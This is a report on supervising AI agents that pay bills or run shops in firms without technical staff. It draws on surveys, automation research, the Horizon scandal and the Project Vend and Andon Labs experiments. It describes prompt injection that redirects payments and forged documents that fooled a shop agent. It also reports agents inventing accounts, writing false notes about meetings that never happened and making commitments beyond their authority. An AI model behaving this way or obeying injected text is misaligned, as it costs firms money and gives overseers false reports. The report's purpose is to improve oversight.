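# Oversight of AI agents with operational authority in firms that lack technical expertise

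## What does it mean to give an AI agent authority inside a firm without technical staff?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. A language model is a program that learned to handle language from very large amounts of text. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent also operates other software. It can search a mailbox, fill in a form, check the result and choose its next step. A firm gives an agent operational authority, meaning permission to take actions that bind or change the firm, when it connects the agent to its accounts or its bank and lets it pay bills, order stock or change records.

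Many of the firms that can now buy such agents employ nobody who could build, test or inspect one. A firm like this is non-technical whatever its size, whether it is a dental practice or a haulage company with three hundred drivers and no software engineers. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports on a survey of small and medium-sized enterprises for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. To fill gaps in digital skills, 32% of the firms searched the internet, 29% hired outside consultants, 24% turned to personal networks and 21% used generative AI.

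In a firm without technical staff, the owner or bookkeeper has to supervise software whose workings they cannot examine. The difficulty depends on what the agent does and which permissions it holds. The example of a single supplier's bill illustrates most of this.

### One invoice, from the inbox to the bank

Suppose a garden centre with fourteen employees orders 200 terracotta pots at £9.20 each. Twenty arrive broken, and the person at the back door writes "180" on the delivery note. A week later the supplier emails an invoice for all 200, which comes to £1,840. The garden centre has an agent that handles its bills. (To say that software "decides" something means only that its output settles which of several things happens next.)

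The agent starts by reading the email, so it needs permission to access the mailbox. It has to classify the message as an invoice rather than a quotation or reminder, then identify the supplier, amount, due date and bank account. Products that do this are already on the market. The research firm Forrester, introducing its report *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*, describes agents that take in invoices from emails and supplier websites, check the tax and supplier details and look for duplicates.

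Even permission to read gives strangers a way to reach the agent, since anyone can email the firm. Prompt injection is text in an email, document or web page that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a stranger might use white type on a white page to hide an instruction to replace a supplier's bank details before paying. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive both the owner's instructions and the stranger's attachment as text, and have no fully reliable way to tell which text is an instruction to follow.

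Next the agent looks for the order behind the bill. Bookkeepers compare the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, and pay when all three agree. To do the same, the agent needs permission to read the purchasing and stock records. Here the order and the invoice both show 200 pots, while the delivery note shows 180. The agent can detect this discrepancy only if someone has entered the delivery note in the records. It must then decide whether to pay in full and ask for a credit, pay £1,656 for the unbroken pots, or stop and ask a person. According to Forrester, agents can handle partial deliveries, propose a resolution based on how earlier cases were resolved, and send a person only the cases that remain ambiguous. This saves a great deal of labour, but it also means that the agent decides which bills are ambiguous enough for a person to see.

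So far nothing in the firm has changed. To enter the bill in the ledger, the firm's running record of what it owns and owes, the agent needs permission to write as well as to read. It chooses a tax code, a month and an account, which depends on whether the pots are for sale or for the centre's own displays. A wrong choice moves no money, but it can distort the profit figure or the tax return, and perhaps nobody looks at that line again until the year end.

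The agent then schedules a payment of £1,656 for the due date, to the account it has on file. Firms can often separate the permission to prepare a payment from the permission to release it, and add an approval step between them, where the agent must wait for a person's consent. An agent that holds both permissions can send the money without anyone at the firm being involved.

Last, the agent tells the owner that it paid for the pots, that the delivery was twenty short, and that it requested a credit note. This requires permission to send messages, and if the agent also wrote to the supplier about the credit note, it spoke for the firm to an outsider. The agent also decides what to mention and what to leave out. The model generates the report about its own work, unlike a log that the accounting software keeps automatically. An owner who reads only the report knows only what the agent included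 about the matching, the entry and the payment.

Without permission to write to the ledger and release payments, the same agent, running the same model, would be a drafting assistant that proposes entries and payments for the bookkeeper to carry out. If she notices an error in a draft, she loses some time, but when an agent acts wrongly on its own authority, the error takes effect at once, and someone then has to discover it and try to get the money back. Agents with this kind of authority do fail in practice. Buyers cannot tell from a product's name which of the two they are getting, so the list of permissions is a better guide. Forrester warns that "agentic branding is widespread, but real autonomy is not."

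An agent that holds every permission in the chain also undoes segregation of duties, the rule that no single person or program controls every step of a transaction. If one employee orders the pots, another counts them on delivery and a third pays, a false bill gets through only if at least two of them make mistakes or collude. Small firms already struggle to follow this rule because they have so few people, and an agent that reads, matches, enters and pays bills concentrates the duties further.

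Reconciliation, which means comparing the firm's own records with an independent source such as a bank statement, loses less of its value when an agent takes over. The agent produced both the ledger entry and the report to the owner, so their agreement proves little. The bank statement will show that £1,656 left the account and where it went, but someone still has to know whether that destination belongs to the supplier of the pots.

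### Who can see what

Several organisations are involved in that one payment. The garden centre bought its agent from a vendor, and vendors often build their products on a language model from another company, the model developer. Inside the firm, one person is the overseer, responsible for checking the agent and stopping it if necessary. In a small business, this is likely to be the owner or the bookkeeper, who also has other work to do.

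Knowledge about the agent and its work is split among the overseer, the vendor and the model developer. The overseer sees the invoice, the broken pots, the bank statement and the settings and reports the vendor shows her. She does not usually see the standing instructions the vendor wrote for the agent, and she may not know when the vendor swaps one model for another. The vendor knows both and can compare errors across many customers, but it does not know that this supplier packs badly. Its contract is also likely to limit its liability for the agent's mistakes. The model developer knows most about the model's training and testing but may never have heard of the garden centre.

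Economists have long studied a version of this difficulty, which they call the principal–agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent, such as an employee, broker or lawyer, who knows more about the work than the principal does. The principal sees the result but little of what led to it, and so cannot easily tell skill from luck, or an honest mistake from self-dealing. Employers respond with bonuses, inspections and the threat of dismissal. Software has no wage to lose, so incentives can influence only the vendor, which wants to keep its customer. The firm can still inspect the software's work, but the gap in knowledge may be wider than it is with a person. An owner who has never kept books still has a fair idea of how a tired or dishonest bookkeeper goes wrong, but not of how a language model does.

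The firm addresses that gap through oversight, which begins before the agent starts work. The overseer sets a delegation boundary, which defines what the agent may do alone, what needs approval and what it may never do. The garden centre might let its agent pay known suppliers up to £500, require consent above that, and forbid any change to a supplier's bank details. Once the agent is running, someone monitors it, for instance by reading the list of scheduled payments each morning. Monitoring is of little use unless the same person can intervene, by holding a payment or cutting off the agent's access to the bank. Afterwards someone reviews the work through reconciliation and the audit trail, the records that let a person reconstruct who or what did each thing and on what authority.

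Overseeing an agent takes some technical expertise, but less than the subject suggests. A bookkeeper who knows that twenty pots were thrown away can see that a bill for £1,840 is wrong without knowing how a language model works. She also knows which suppliers send duplicate bills and roughly what a pot should cost. Non-technical firms have plenty of this business knowledge. They need technical expertise to work out why the agent misread a delivery note, how often it will do so again, and whether a hidden line in an attachment could redirect a payment. Business knowledge is therefore good for judging individual bills but a poor guide to errors that no human clerk would make.

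Setting an agent's permissions takes both business sense and technical skill. A manager can decide that an agent should never touch bank details, but somebody then has to find the setting and confirm that it works. Firms may not do this routinely. Only 13% of the firms that Bianchini and colleagues surveyed said they regularly review even their staff's access to information systems.

### How common such use is

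Most surveys of AI in business cover much more than agents that act. The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of employers whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks, so a florist who had a chatbot write an advertisement can answer yes. In the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, which covers December 2025 to May 2026, between 17% and 20% of businesses reported using AI, as did around 14% of those in retail.

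The share has risen since. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's tabulation of the same survey, puts it at 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026. It was 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November, by which time an executive order had led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. Among smaller firms, the share varies little with size. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the software developer Willison (2026) averaged six successive surveys to early October and found 21% to 24% in every size class below 50 employees, compared with 40.7% for firms with 250 or more.

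The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026) reports that 66% of small businesses use AI, a far higher figure than the Census Bureau's. The two figures presumably differ because the surveys have different respondents and count different things as use. Neither figure separates agents from other kinds of AI.

How firms use AI is more informative. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to a longer Census questionnaire, which had a response rate of around 10%. Of the firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing, and 66% use it only to augment tasks, without handing any over. Sourcing, which would cover the order for the pots, is among the functions least likely to involve AI. The firms' answers may also miss some use because, according to the paper's abstract, workers sometimes use AI in their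 tasks where the firm has not formally adopted it.

The OECD survey by Bianchini and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on agents in small firms. It gathered 2,018 responses from twelve countries between late 2025 and early 2026, and 61% of the firms used AI of some kind. Only 3.6% used agentic AI, or roughly 45 firms out of 1,240 responses, about three quarters of which came from Japan. These firms mainly used it to automate work with several steps, such as managing bookings, invoices or marketing campaigns. The 1,240 responses are probably just the AI users, since they make up very close to 61% of the whole sample. If so, the share of all surveyed firms with an agent is nearer 2%.

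Even this may be too high for small firms in general. The OECD describes the sample as non-representative, and the questionnaire went out through online platforms such as Amazon and Rakuten to businesses that already trade or work there. In the official 2025 statistics that Bianchini and colleagues cite for comparison, 17% of small firms and 30% of medium-sized firms used AI, compared with 61% in the survey.

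The survey is now about a year old, and larger companies have since expanded their use of AI agents. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey for the consultancy McKinsey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) found that 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share stayed flat at 22% among organisations below $1 billion, a group that includes companies with large technical departments. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that the 1,719 answers come from individuals describing their employers and are not a count of firms.

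The same McKinsey survey gives much lower numbers for finance and purchasing. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 5% of respondents were scaling agents in strategy and corporate finance, and 5% in supply chain or inventory management, the lowest shares in the table. PYMNTS's *Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (2026) reports that the share of finance teams using generative AI to manage cash flow rose from 16% to 80% in a year, while the share using agentic AI for it went from 6% to 5%.

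The 5% figures are a better guide to agents in finance than a poll by the website Startups.co.uk, in which 37% of small businesses said they use AI to automate accounts payable, the bills a firm owes. TechRadar's *Is AI really helping your SMB?*, which covers the poll, gives no sample size, and "AI" in that question could mean either a scanner that reads invoices or an agent that pays them. The 5% figures probably still overstate how common agents are in firms like the garden centre, which has a bookkeeper and no finance team, and they do not separate agents that release payments from agents that only prepare them.

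## What did earlier office automation show about supervising software?

Few firms like the garden centre have used an AI agent long enough to learn much from it. But offices have been handing routine work to simpler software for decades, and researchers, auditors, an English court and a public inquiry have documented how people supervised it.

### How a bot works and how it breaks

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that repeats fixed, rule-based steps through the same screens that staff use. Practitioners call each program a bot. In Hurst's *Q&A* (2023), the accounting researcher Nathan Waddoups calls a bot "an Excel macro on steroids" because it works across several programs, not just within a spreadsheet.

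Suppose the garden centre had bought a bot ten years ago. Every morning it would have opened the mailbox, saved the invoices from one supplier, found the number beside the words "Total due", typed it into the "Amount" box of the accounting program and clicked "Save". The bookkeeper could have built it herself by arranging blocks in a flowchart. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) explains that bots work through a firm's existing programs without altering them, so the firm doesn't need an IT department project.

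The same design makes bots fragile. The earliest tools of this kind replayed recorded mouse movements, so they failed if a button moved. Newer ones identify the button by its label in the underlying code, so they still work if it moves but may fail if the screen is redesigned. A bot that cannot find its button usually stops, and somebody notices. Changes in format or in the firm's rules can be worse. If the supplier starts printing "Total due" above the tax line, the bot enters the wrong amount every morning and reports success. If the owner decides that bills above £500 now need her consent, the bot goes on entering them until someone edits the flowchart. Both are silent errors, mistakes that leave the work looking complete and trigger no warning.

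Some bots read text from an image of the screen. Alexiou (2020) points out in *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation* that such a bot could miss a decimal point and read a $1,000.00 invoice as $100,000. Firms can add a human check, but people tend to agree with a bot that is nearly always right, and a thorough check means doing the work again.

A test at a Brazilian breast clinic shows how ordinary these faults are. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) describes a bot the team wrote to download patients' scan reports from a laboratory's website. The site displayed each report in one of several frames on the page, and the bot's rule was to take the largest. Sometimes the largest frame was the wrong one or had not finished loading. Over two rounds, the bot collected all 142 reports it was meant to, along with five wrong documents. The developers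 found the cause in the logs and corrected the rule, and the fault did not return. Without developers, the clinic would have had no explanation for the five wrong documents.

*How do you audit a robot?*, guidance from the English accountancy body ICAEW, warns that a bot can make many errors before anyone realises. It recommends running the bot alongside the manual process at first and comparing the results, testing its off switch, and naming the person who decides when its rules need to change. A firm can do all of this without a programmer, although it might need one to change the rules.

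### Fewer failures, then less scrutiny

Automation could improve a firm's accounts overall even if bots make mistakes, because clerks make them too. Ashraf (2024), in *Does automation improve financial reporting?*, tested this on companies listed in the United States. Every quarter, these companies must disclose any material change to the controls over their accounts in the Controls and Procedures section of their filings. Ashraf searched those sections for 27 terms, including "machine learning" and any word containing "automat", read every matching passage, and identified 422 companies that had introduced automation. Solo Cup, for example, disclosed software that automated the approval of suppliers and purchase orders. Quintana Energy Services disclosed a process that stopped one person from both creating and posting an entry in the ledger. About half the companies did not name the area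 they had automated. Among those that did, the most common area was expenses and payables, named by 73 companies.

Ashraf then checked whether each company had a material weakness, a gap in its controls serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could get through. The data covered 25,604 company-years from 2009 to 2019. Companies that had automated had 61.8% lower odds of a material weakness. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For a company that would otherwise face a 10% risk, the result implies a risk of about 4%.

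The analysis compares each company with itself over time, which rules out stable differences between companies as the explanation. Other explanations remain possible because companies choose when to automate. Ashraf also matched companies that automated with similar ones that never did. The automating companies started out about 22 percentage points more likely to have a material weakness, and the gap then shrank by about 17 points. Some of them were presumably automating because their controls were already failing, and a company that sets out to repair its controls may well improve with or without new software. The result held when Ashraf tested for this and for the effect of other computer upgrades made at the same time. Weaknesses also fell in the specific area of accounting that a company had automated, such as payables, though this evidence was less consistent when Ashraf put all the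 areas into one model.

Ashraf also studied monitoring of the accounts, using audit fees as a measure of the outside auditor's effort and counting meetings of the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts. In the first year after automation, fees were about 5% higher and meetings about 7% more frequent. Both then declined, falling below their starting levels by the fourth year on the fitted trend. By the eleventh year, fees were about 16% lower and meetings about 18% less frequent.

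Controls still failed occasionally at automated companies, and in later years investors reacted more strongly when they did. Ashraf measured share returns over the three days around 731 disclosures of a material weakness. In the first years after automation, returns at automated companies did not differ detectably from those at other companies. By the eleventh year, the estimated return was about 19 percentage points lower at automated companies. Ashraf attributes this to auditors and directors becoming less vigilant once the software had proved reliable, which made the failures that did occur more serious.

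These results could have other explanations. Automated records may be cheaper to audit, so a lower fee may not mean less care. A failure may also alarm investors more when they had trusted the company's controls. The sample ends in 2019, so few of its companies can have used automation for a decade, which makes the direction of these trends more certain than their size.

The findings apply only loosely to small firms. Big Four accountancy firms audited 83% of the sample. The companies also rarely disclosed which technology they had installed, so Ashraf could not separate simple bots from machine learning. A firm with one bookkeeper might gain more than a listed company from software that never skips a step, but it has no audit committee, and often no auditor, to provide extra scrutiny in the first years. That scrutiny may partly explain why automation worked well in the listed companies.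 For the garden centre, the study makes it plausible that automation prevents errors and that attention fades after a few good years, but it gives no usable estimate of either effect.

### Bots that nobody had counted

Ashraf could study only the automation that companies disclosed, and a company may not know how much it has. Marc Eulerich, Nathan Waddoups, Martin Wagener and David Wood interviewed 26 people who dealt with RPA at a Fortune 500 company. They then put their findings to 16 heads of internal audit, 22 specialists in auditing computer systems and the company's external auditors. According to Accounting Today's *5 key challenges with RPA*, one interviewee knew of 185 bots and conceded that there could be more. The external auditor had found some that were important to the audit but that the company's financial reporting team did not know about.

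The interviewees traced much of this to the qualities that made bots attractive. Bots were cheap, and staff could build them without programming or telling the IT department. Some used bots to keep a bad process running when they should have redesigned it. Bots also needed passwords, which made them a target for thieves, and they did not adapt when a process changed, producing bad data that users did not always recognise. The cost of monitoring and testing bots reduced the savings. Managers disagreed about how much freedom to give the staff who built them.

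The last problem was lost knowledge. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* reports that employees who rely on bots may forget how to do the task by hand. A large company can hire someone who remembers, but if the garden centre's bookkeeper stops handling bills, the firm slowly loses the business knowledge she uses to spot a wrong one.

These interviews describe what went wrong at one very large company, so they cannot show how often the same problems occur elsewhere. The company lost count even though it had an IT department and internal auditors.

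The four researchers next worked with a Fortune 500 company on a remedy. *Development of a Framework of Key Internal Control and Governance Principles* (Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues, 2024) sets out 14 requirements in four areas. COSO, the US body that sets the standard framework for internal control, then commissioned guidance based on them, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024). The requirements are as follows.

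| Area | What the firm should do |
|---|---|
| Deciding to use a bot | Check whether existing software or an existing bot can do the job; make sure the bot follows the firm's IT rules and its developers are competent; identify the bots that affect internal controls |
| Access | Limit who can reach the bot's code; enforce password and security policies |
| Changes | Keep an accurate list of all bots that run unattended; set up a formal process for changes; limit who can put a change into live use |
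| Operations | Configure and monitor the servers; have a procedure for incidents; log departures from the bot's schedule; have backup and recovery plans |

Some of these measures need no technical skill. An owner can keep a list of bots, restrict who holds the passwords, write down what to do when a bot fails and make sure that somebody can still pay the bills by hand. Others depend on controls and staff that a firm with fourteen employees does not have and will not get. The COSO guidance is written for firms that already have strong internal controls, and it recommends a central RPA unit, a governance committee and having one person write a change and another install it.

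The evidence that the requirements work is also modest. The researchers presented the framework to 84 professionals, who judged it useful, but their opinion does not show that firms following it had fewer failures.

### Where the 30–50% failure rate comes from

Writers on robotic process automation (RPA) often repeat that 30% to 50% of first projects fail. The figure comes from *Get ready for robots* (2016), a marketing paper by EY, a consultancy that sells help with RPA. EY wrote that it had seen "as many as 30 to 50%" of initial projects fail. It didn't say how many projects it had seen, how it selected them or what it counted as failure. EY also wrote that clients often called it in after a first attempt had gone wrong, so its consultants probably saw a higher failure rate than is typical.

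The claim became firmer as it was repeated. EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) attributed the figure to "an EY study" and dropped the words "as many as". UiPath, which sells RPA software, wrote in its blog post *Why Some RPA Deployments Fail. And What You Can Do About It* that projects "initially fail", rather than that initial projects fail. This wording suggests that the projects succeed later.

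The original paper is mostly about project management. Its ten common problems include having no business case, choosing too complex a process and forgetting the IT infrastructure. In EY's worked example, three such problems together make a project that should take two to four weeks take ten to fifteen, and delays like that give senior managers a reason to withdraw support. A project counted as "failed" may never have gone into use, so the figure doesn't show how often a working bot makes mistakes or how often its supervisors miss them.

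EY observed that most business users could automate a simple process after a day or two of training. Building an automation reliable enough for daily use took at least two weeks in a classroom, followed by two to three months of supervised practice. Staff at a non-technical firm can therefore build a bot long before they can judge whether it is safe to rely on.

### Horizon, and the operators who could not see the data

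The unsupervisable office software that did the most harm in Britain was Horizon, an accounting system that involved neither bots nor AI. Fujitsu supplied it, at first through its subsidiary ICL, and the Post Office installed it in branches from 1999. Most branches are run by subpostmasters, self-employed people who often keep a shop on the same premises. Staff entered each transaction at the counter. At the end of an accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock and compared them with Horizon's figures. If the branch held less than Horizon showed, the Post Office required the subpostmaster to make up the difference.

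Reconciling subpostmasters' counts with the records in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, exposed discrepancies, as intended. But the Post Office assumed that Horizon was right and treated each discrepancy as evidence against the person who had counted. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, about 700 of them in prosecutions brought by the Post Office itself. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and the subpostmasters had little means of producing such evidence.

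In 2019 the High Court ruled on a claim by 555 people, most of them subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates. Bates had run a branch in Llandudno until 2003, when the Post Office ended his contract. He had refused to accept liability for figures he could not check. In the December judgment, known as *Horizon Issues*, Mr Justice Fraser found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust", and that bugs in the system had repeatedly caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. At Dalmellington in Scotland, for example, a screen froze in 2015 while an operator was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The operator pressed the key again, Horizon recorded the delivery four times, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

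Fraser also found that Horizon gave subpostmasters no warning when a bug had affected their accounts, and that the reports available in the branch were not enough to trace the cause of a shortfall. Fujitsu held fuller records that the Post Office could request but subpostmasters could not. Fujitsu's staff could also insert or change transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

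A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the early version of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of what happened. Parliament had passed a law in 2024 quashing most of the convictions.

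The subpostmasters understood their business. They knew their takings, counted their own cash, and in many cases telephoned the helpline to report that the figures were wrong. But they lacked access to the records that would have shown why, and without those records technical training would have helped little. Their contracts also put them in a weak position to argue.

The garden centre is in some respects better placed than the Post Office's branches were. It chooses its vendor, holds its own bank statements and can cancel the contract, whereas the Post Office imposed Horizon on its branches and could prosecute the people who ran them. The garden centre's bookkeeper may be a closer parallel to those people. If an agent pays a bill twice and the ledger looks in order, the owner may first suspect the bookkeeper, who would then need records from the vendor to clear herself.

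### What carries over to AI agents

Horizon and RPA bots follow rules written in advance, while an agent's steps may differ from one invoice to the next. *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (2026) describes this as a move from "deterministic rule execution to probabilistic reasoning". A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input.

The Brazilian experiment shows the difference in practice, because Schulz and colleagues gave the same job to an agent. The bot and the agent each processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, although nobody had changed its task. Over both rounds it also collected 11 documents it should not have, against the bot's five. It took 207 seconds per patient, compared with 16 for the bot, and cost about six times as much per report.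 (The paper also credits the agent with downloading every patient's reports in full, which is hard to reconcile with the five it missed.)

The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small model that newer ones have far surpassed, so its error rate is a poor guide to the agents now on sale. Its inconsistency is more useful for understanding how to supervise them. A bot that handles last month's invoices correctly will handle next month's correctly as long as the format and the rules stay the same. An agent can succeed in one trial and fail in the next, so a firm needs to test it more times than it would a bot, and keep testing it.

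Agents should cope better than bots when a supplier redesigns its invoice, since a language model can find the total wherever it appears. Schulz and colleagues could not test this, because the laboratory's website did not change during the experiment. However, a bot that stops at an unfamiliar screen alerts the overseer to the change, while an agent may work around it and finish the job, correctly or not. Agents will probably stop less often than bots, so a larger share of their mistakes may happen without warning.

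An agent's instructions are also a less reliable guide to what it will do than a bot's flowchart is. Anyone patient enough can follow the flowchart and see, for instance, that the bot compares the invoice with the order but never with the delivery note. An agent may be instructed to check the delivery note and still sometimes fail to do so. COSO's requirements for managing changes are also less useful for agents, because they assume that the firm controls the changes, but the vendor often does.

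AI agents raise much the same organisational problems. An agent needs passwords, staff can set one up without telling anyone, and the people who used to do its work will forget how. A firm whose vendor keeps the only full record of an agent's actions could face the same difficulty as the subpostmasters, because that difficulty did not depend on how Horizon worked internally.

According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), many established RPA platforms have added steps that call an agent partway through a fixed sequence. Schulz and colleagues did the reverse and had their agent hand downloading and duplicate checks to ordinary code. The garden centre could buy a product in which a language model reads the invoice and a fixed rule blocks any payment to a new bank account. Its bookkeeper could test that rule with a dummy invoice and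 repeat the test after each update, which would leave her more time to check how the model reads invoices.

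## What has gone wrong when AI agents ran parts of a business?

In early 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, put an AI agent in charge of a small snack shop in its San Francisco office. It ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by giving them real or simulated businesses to run. Project Vend is unusually well documented because Anthropic published the agent's mistakes. The evidence from working firms is less complete, but at least one of them suffered far more harm than a small shop could.

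### A refrigerator and some metal cubes

The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over the messaging program Slack. It could also search the web, keep notes and ask for help by email. Staff from Andon Labs filled the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted as the wholesaler. The suppliers were therefore partly simulated, but the prices and customers were real.

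Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that a shop run by an AI agent lost money over time. Its steepest loss began when an employee jokingly requested a tungsten cube, which made metal cubes popular. The agent quoted prices without research, bought many cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind.

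Customers also talked the agent into discounts and free goods. It gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When one employee questioned this, the agent announced a plan to abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days. Anthropic reports that, for a time, the agent also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

A bookkeeper could catch the invented account by comparing sales with the money received. The same check would not reveal that the cubes were underpriced, because customers paid exactly what the agent had quoted. That required comparing the price with the cost, and nothing in the set-up appears to have made the agent do this or get a person's consent before cutting a price. The customers could see that the prices were too low, but they benefited from them.

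At the end of March the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, who did not exist. After an employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it told customers it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver their orders. Employees objected, and the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then wrote in its notes that it had met with security, who explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting had taken place, but the agent went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode.

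The false entry in the agent's notes may matter more to a small firm than the blazer. The agent kept those notes to carry information from one day to the next, and an overseer who checked them would have read about a meeting that never happened.

### Procedures, tools and an AI chief executive

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs changed several things at once. The agent moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It gained software for tracking customers and suppliers, a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser for comparing prices, and a way to collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to take part in every purchase.

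The agent's instructions now also required it to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering requests for new products. It then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, which were more realistic. A separate agent took over custom clothing and other branded goods.

Anthropic then added an AI "chief executive", Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Afterwards, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up the full price of an item, while a discount gives up only part. The supervision therefore achieved less than the fall in discounts alone would suggest.

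The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop began making steady weekly profits in October 2025, and that the two agents habitually exchanged mystical messages through the night. Anthropic credits the profits mainly to the compulsory procedures and better tools, but also to clearer instructions and the division of work between the shopkeeper and the clothing agent. It thinks the chief executive agent did little good and may have done harm, since it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots.

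This is the judgement of people who watched the experiment closely, not the result of a controlled test. The changes overlapped, the shop expanded to New York and London, and the employees who had pestered the agent for bargains were getting bored. Nobody tested the new model and the procedures separately. Still, a firm can add a compulsory price check without knowing anything about language models, and it is encouraging that Anthropic rates such an ordinary measure most highly.

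The restriction on payments only partly protected the shop's bank balance, because the agents could still make promises to customers, and a business can lose money through a refund or a bad contract as easily as through a transfer. One employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts in the United States. When someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper, which had no authority to hire anyone, offered that person a security job at $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. It also announced that a man called Mihir was the new chief executive after another employee persuaded it, without any evidence, that a vote had been held. The experimenters had to reverse that decision.

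Employees were able to catch these mistakes with ordinary knowledge of business and law because the agent negotiated in Slack channels that many curious people were reading. A supplier's emails with the garden centre's agent would not have that audience.

### Customers with a motive

Anthropic next lent the AI shopkeeper to the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, where reporters tested the set-ups from both phases. The agent's job was to order stock, set prices and make a profit, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). The reporters tried to get goods for free, and one of their methods, using forged board papers, misled the agent.

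*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of reported incidents, describes how a shop's AI agent drove the business broke in three weeks. The agent set prices to zero, gave away stock and approved unsuitable purchases, including a live fish. The reporters who noticed the problems were also the attackers, and nothing suggests that the shop got its goods back.

Few customers of a garden centre will spend three weeks trying to bankrupt it, but a fraudster who wants one large payment needs to succeed only once, and a forged document is a familiar way to do it. People fall for forged letters too. But a bookkeeper who receives minutes of a board meeting she has never heard of can phone a director, and she may already know who the directors are. The agent had the documents and messages that people sent it, some of which the forgers controlled.

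### A store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs has since set up whole shops run by AI agents. According to Fortune (2026), each shop has a lead agent and other agents that handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. People do the physical work, and Andon Labs has built in protections for them.

The San Francisco store, Andon Market, opened on 10 April 2026 under an agent called Luna. The venture had $100,000 and a three-year lease, and Luna chose the products, set the prices and made the hiring decisions (Resident, 2026). Within two weeks Luna had ordered too many candles, according to the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* reports that the store also had too many toilet seat covers and that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

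In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that the agent had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder before it acted. Many human managers would have dismissed the same person, perhaps sooner, but an overseer could not assume from the written policy that the agent was applying it. By September the store was "losing money fast", according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relayed the news site SFGate's account of a visit. Profit may not have been the only aim, though, as a store employee had told Axios that "we're not pushing sales" (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

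The Stockholm café opened in mid-April under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within about a month Mona had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken $5,700 in sales. Some of the money went on setting up, but some went on 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and tinned tomatoes that weren't used in anything on the menu. On some days the café had too much bread, and on others Mona ordered it too late and staff had to take sandwiches off the menu.

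Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the cause was the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Once an old order dropped out of that window, the agent had no record of it and could order the same thing again. If Petersson is right, better judgement about how many napkins to buy would not have helped much, because the agent needed to see a list of open orders each time it bought something. The shopkeeper in Anthropic's office similarly needed to see what its stock had cost. A café owner could see the surplus by opening a cupboard, but only after the agent had spent the money.

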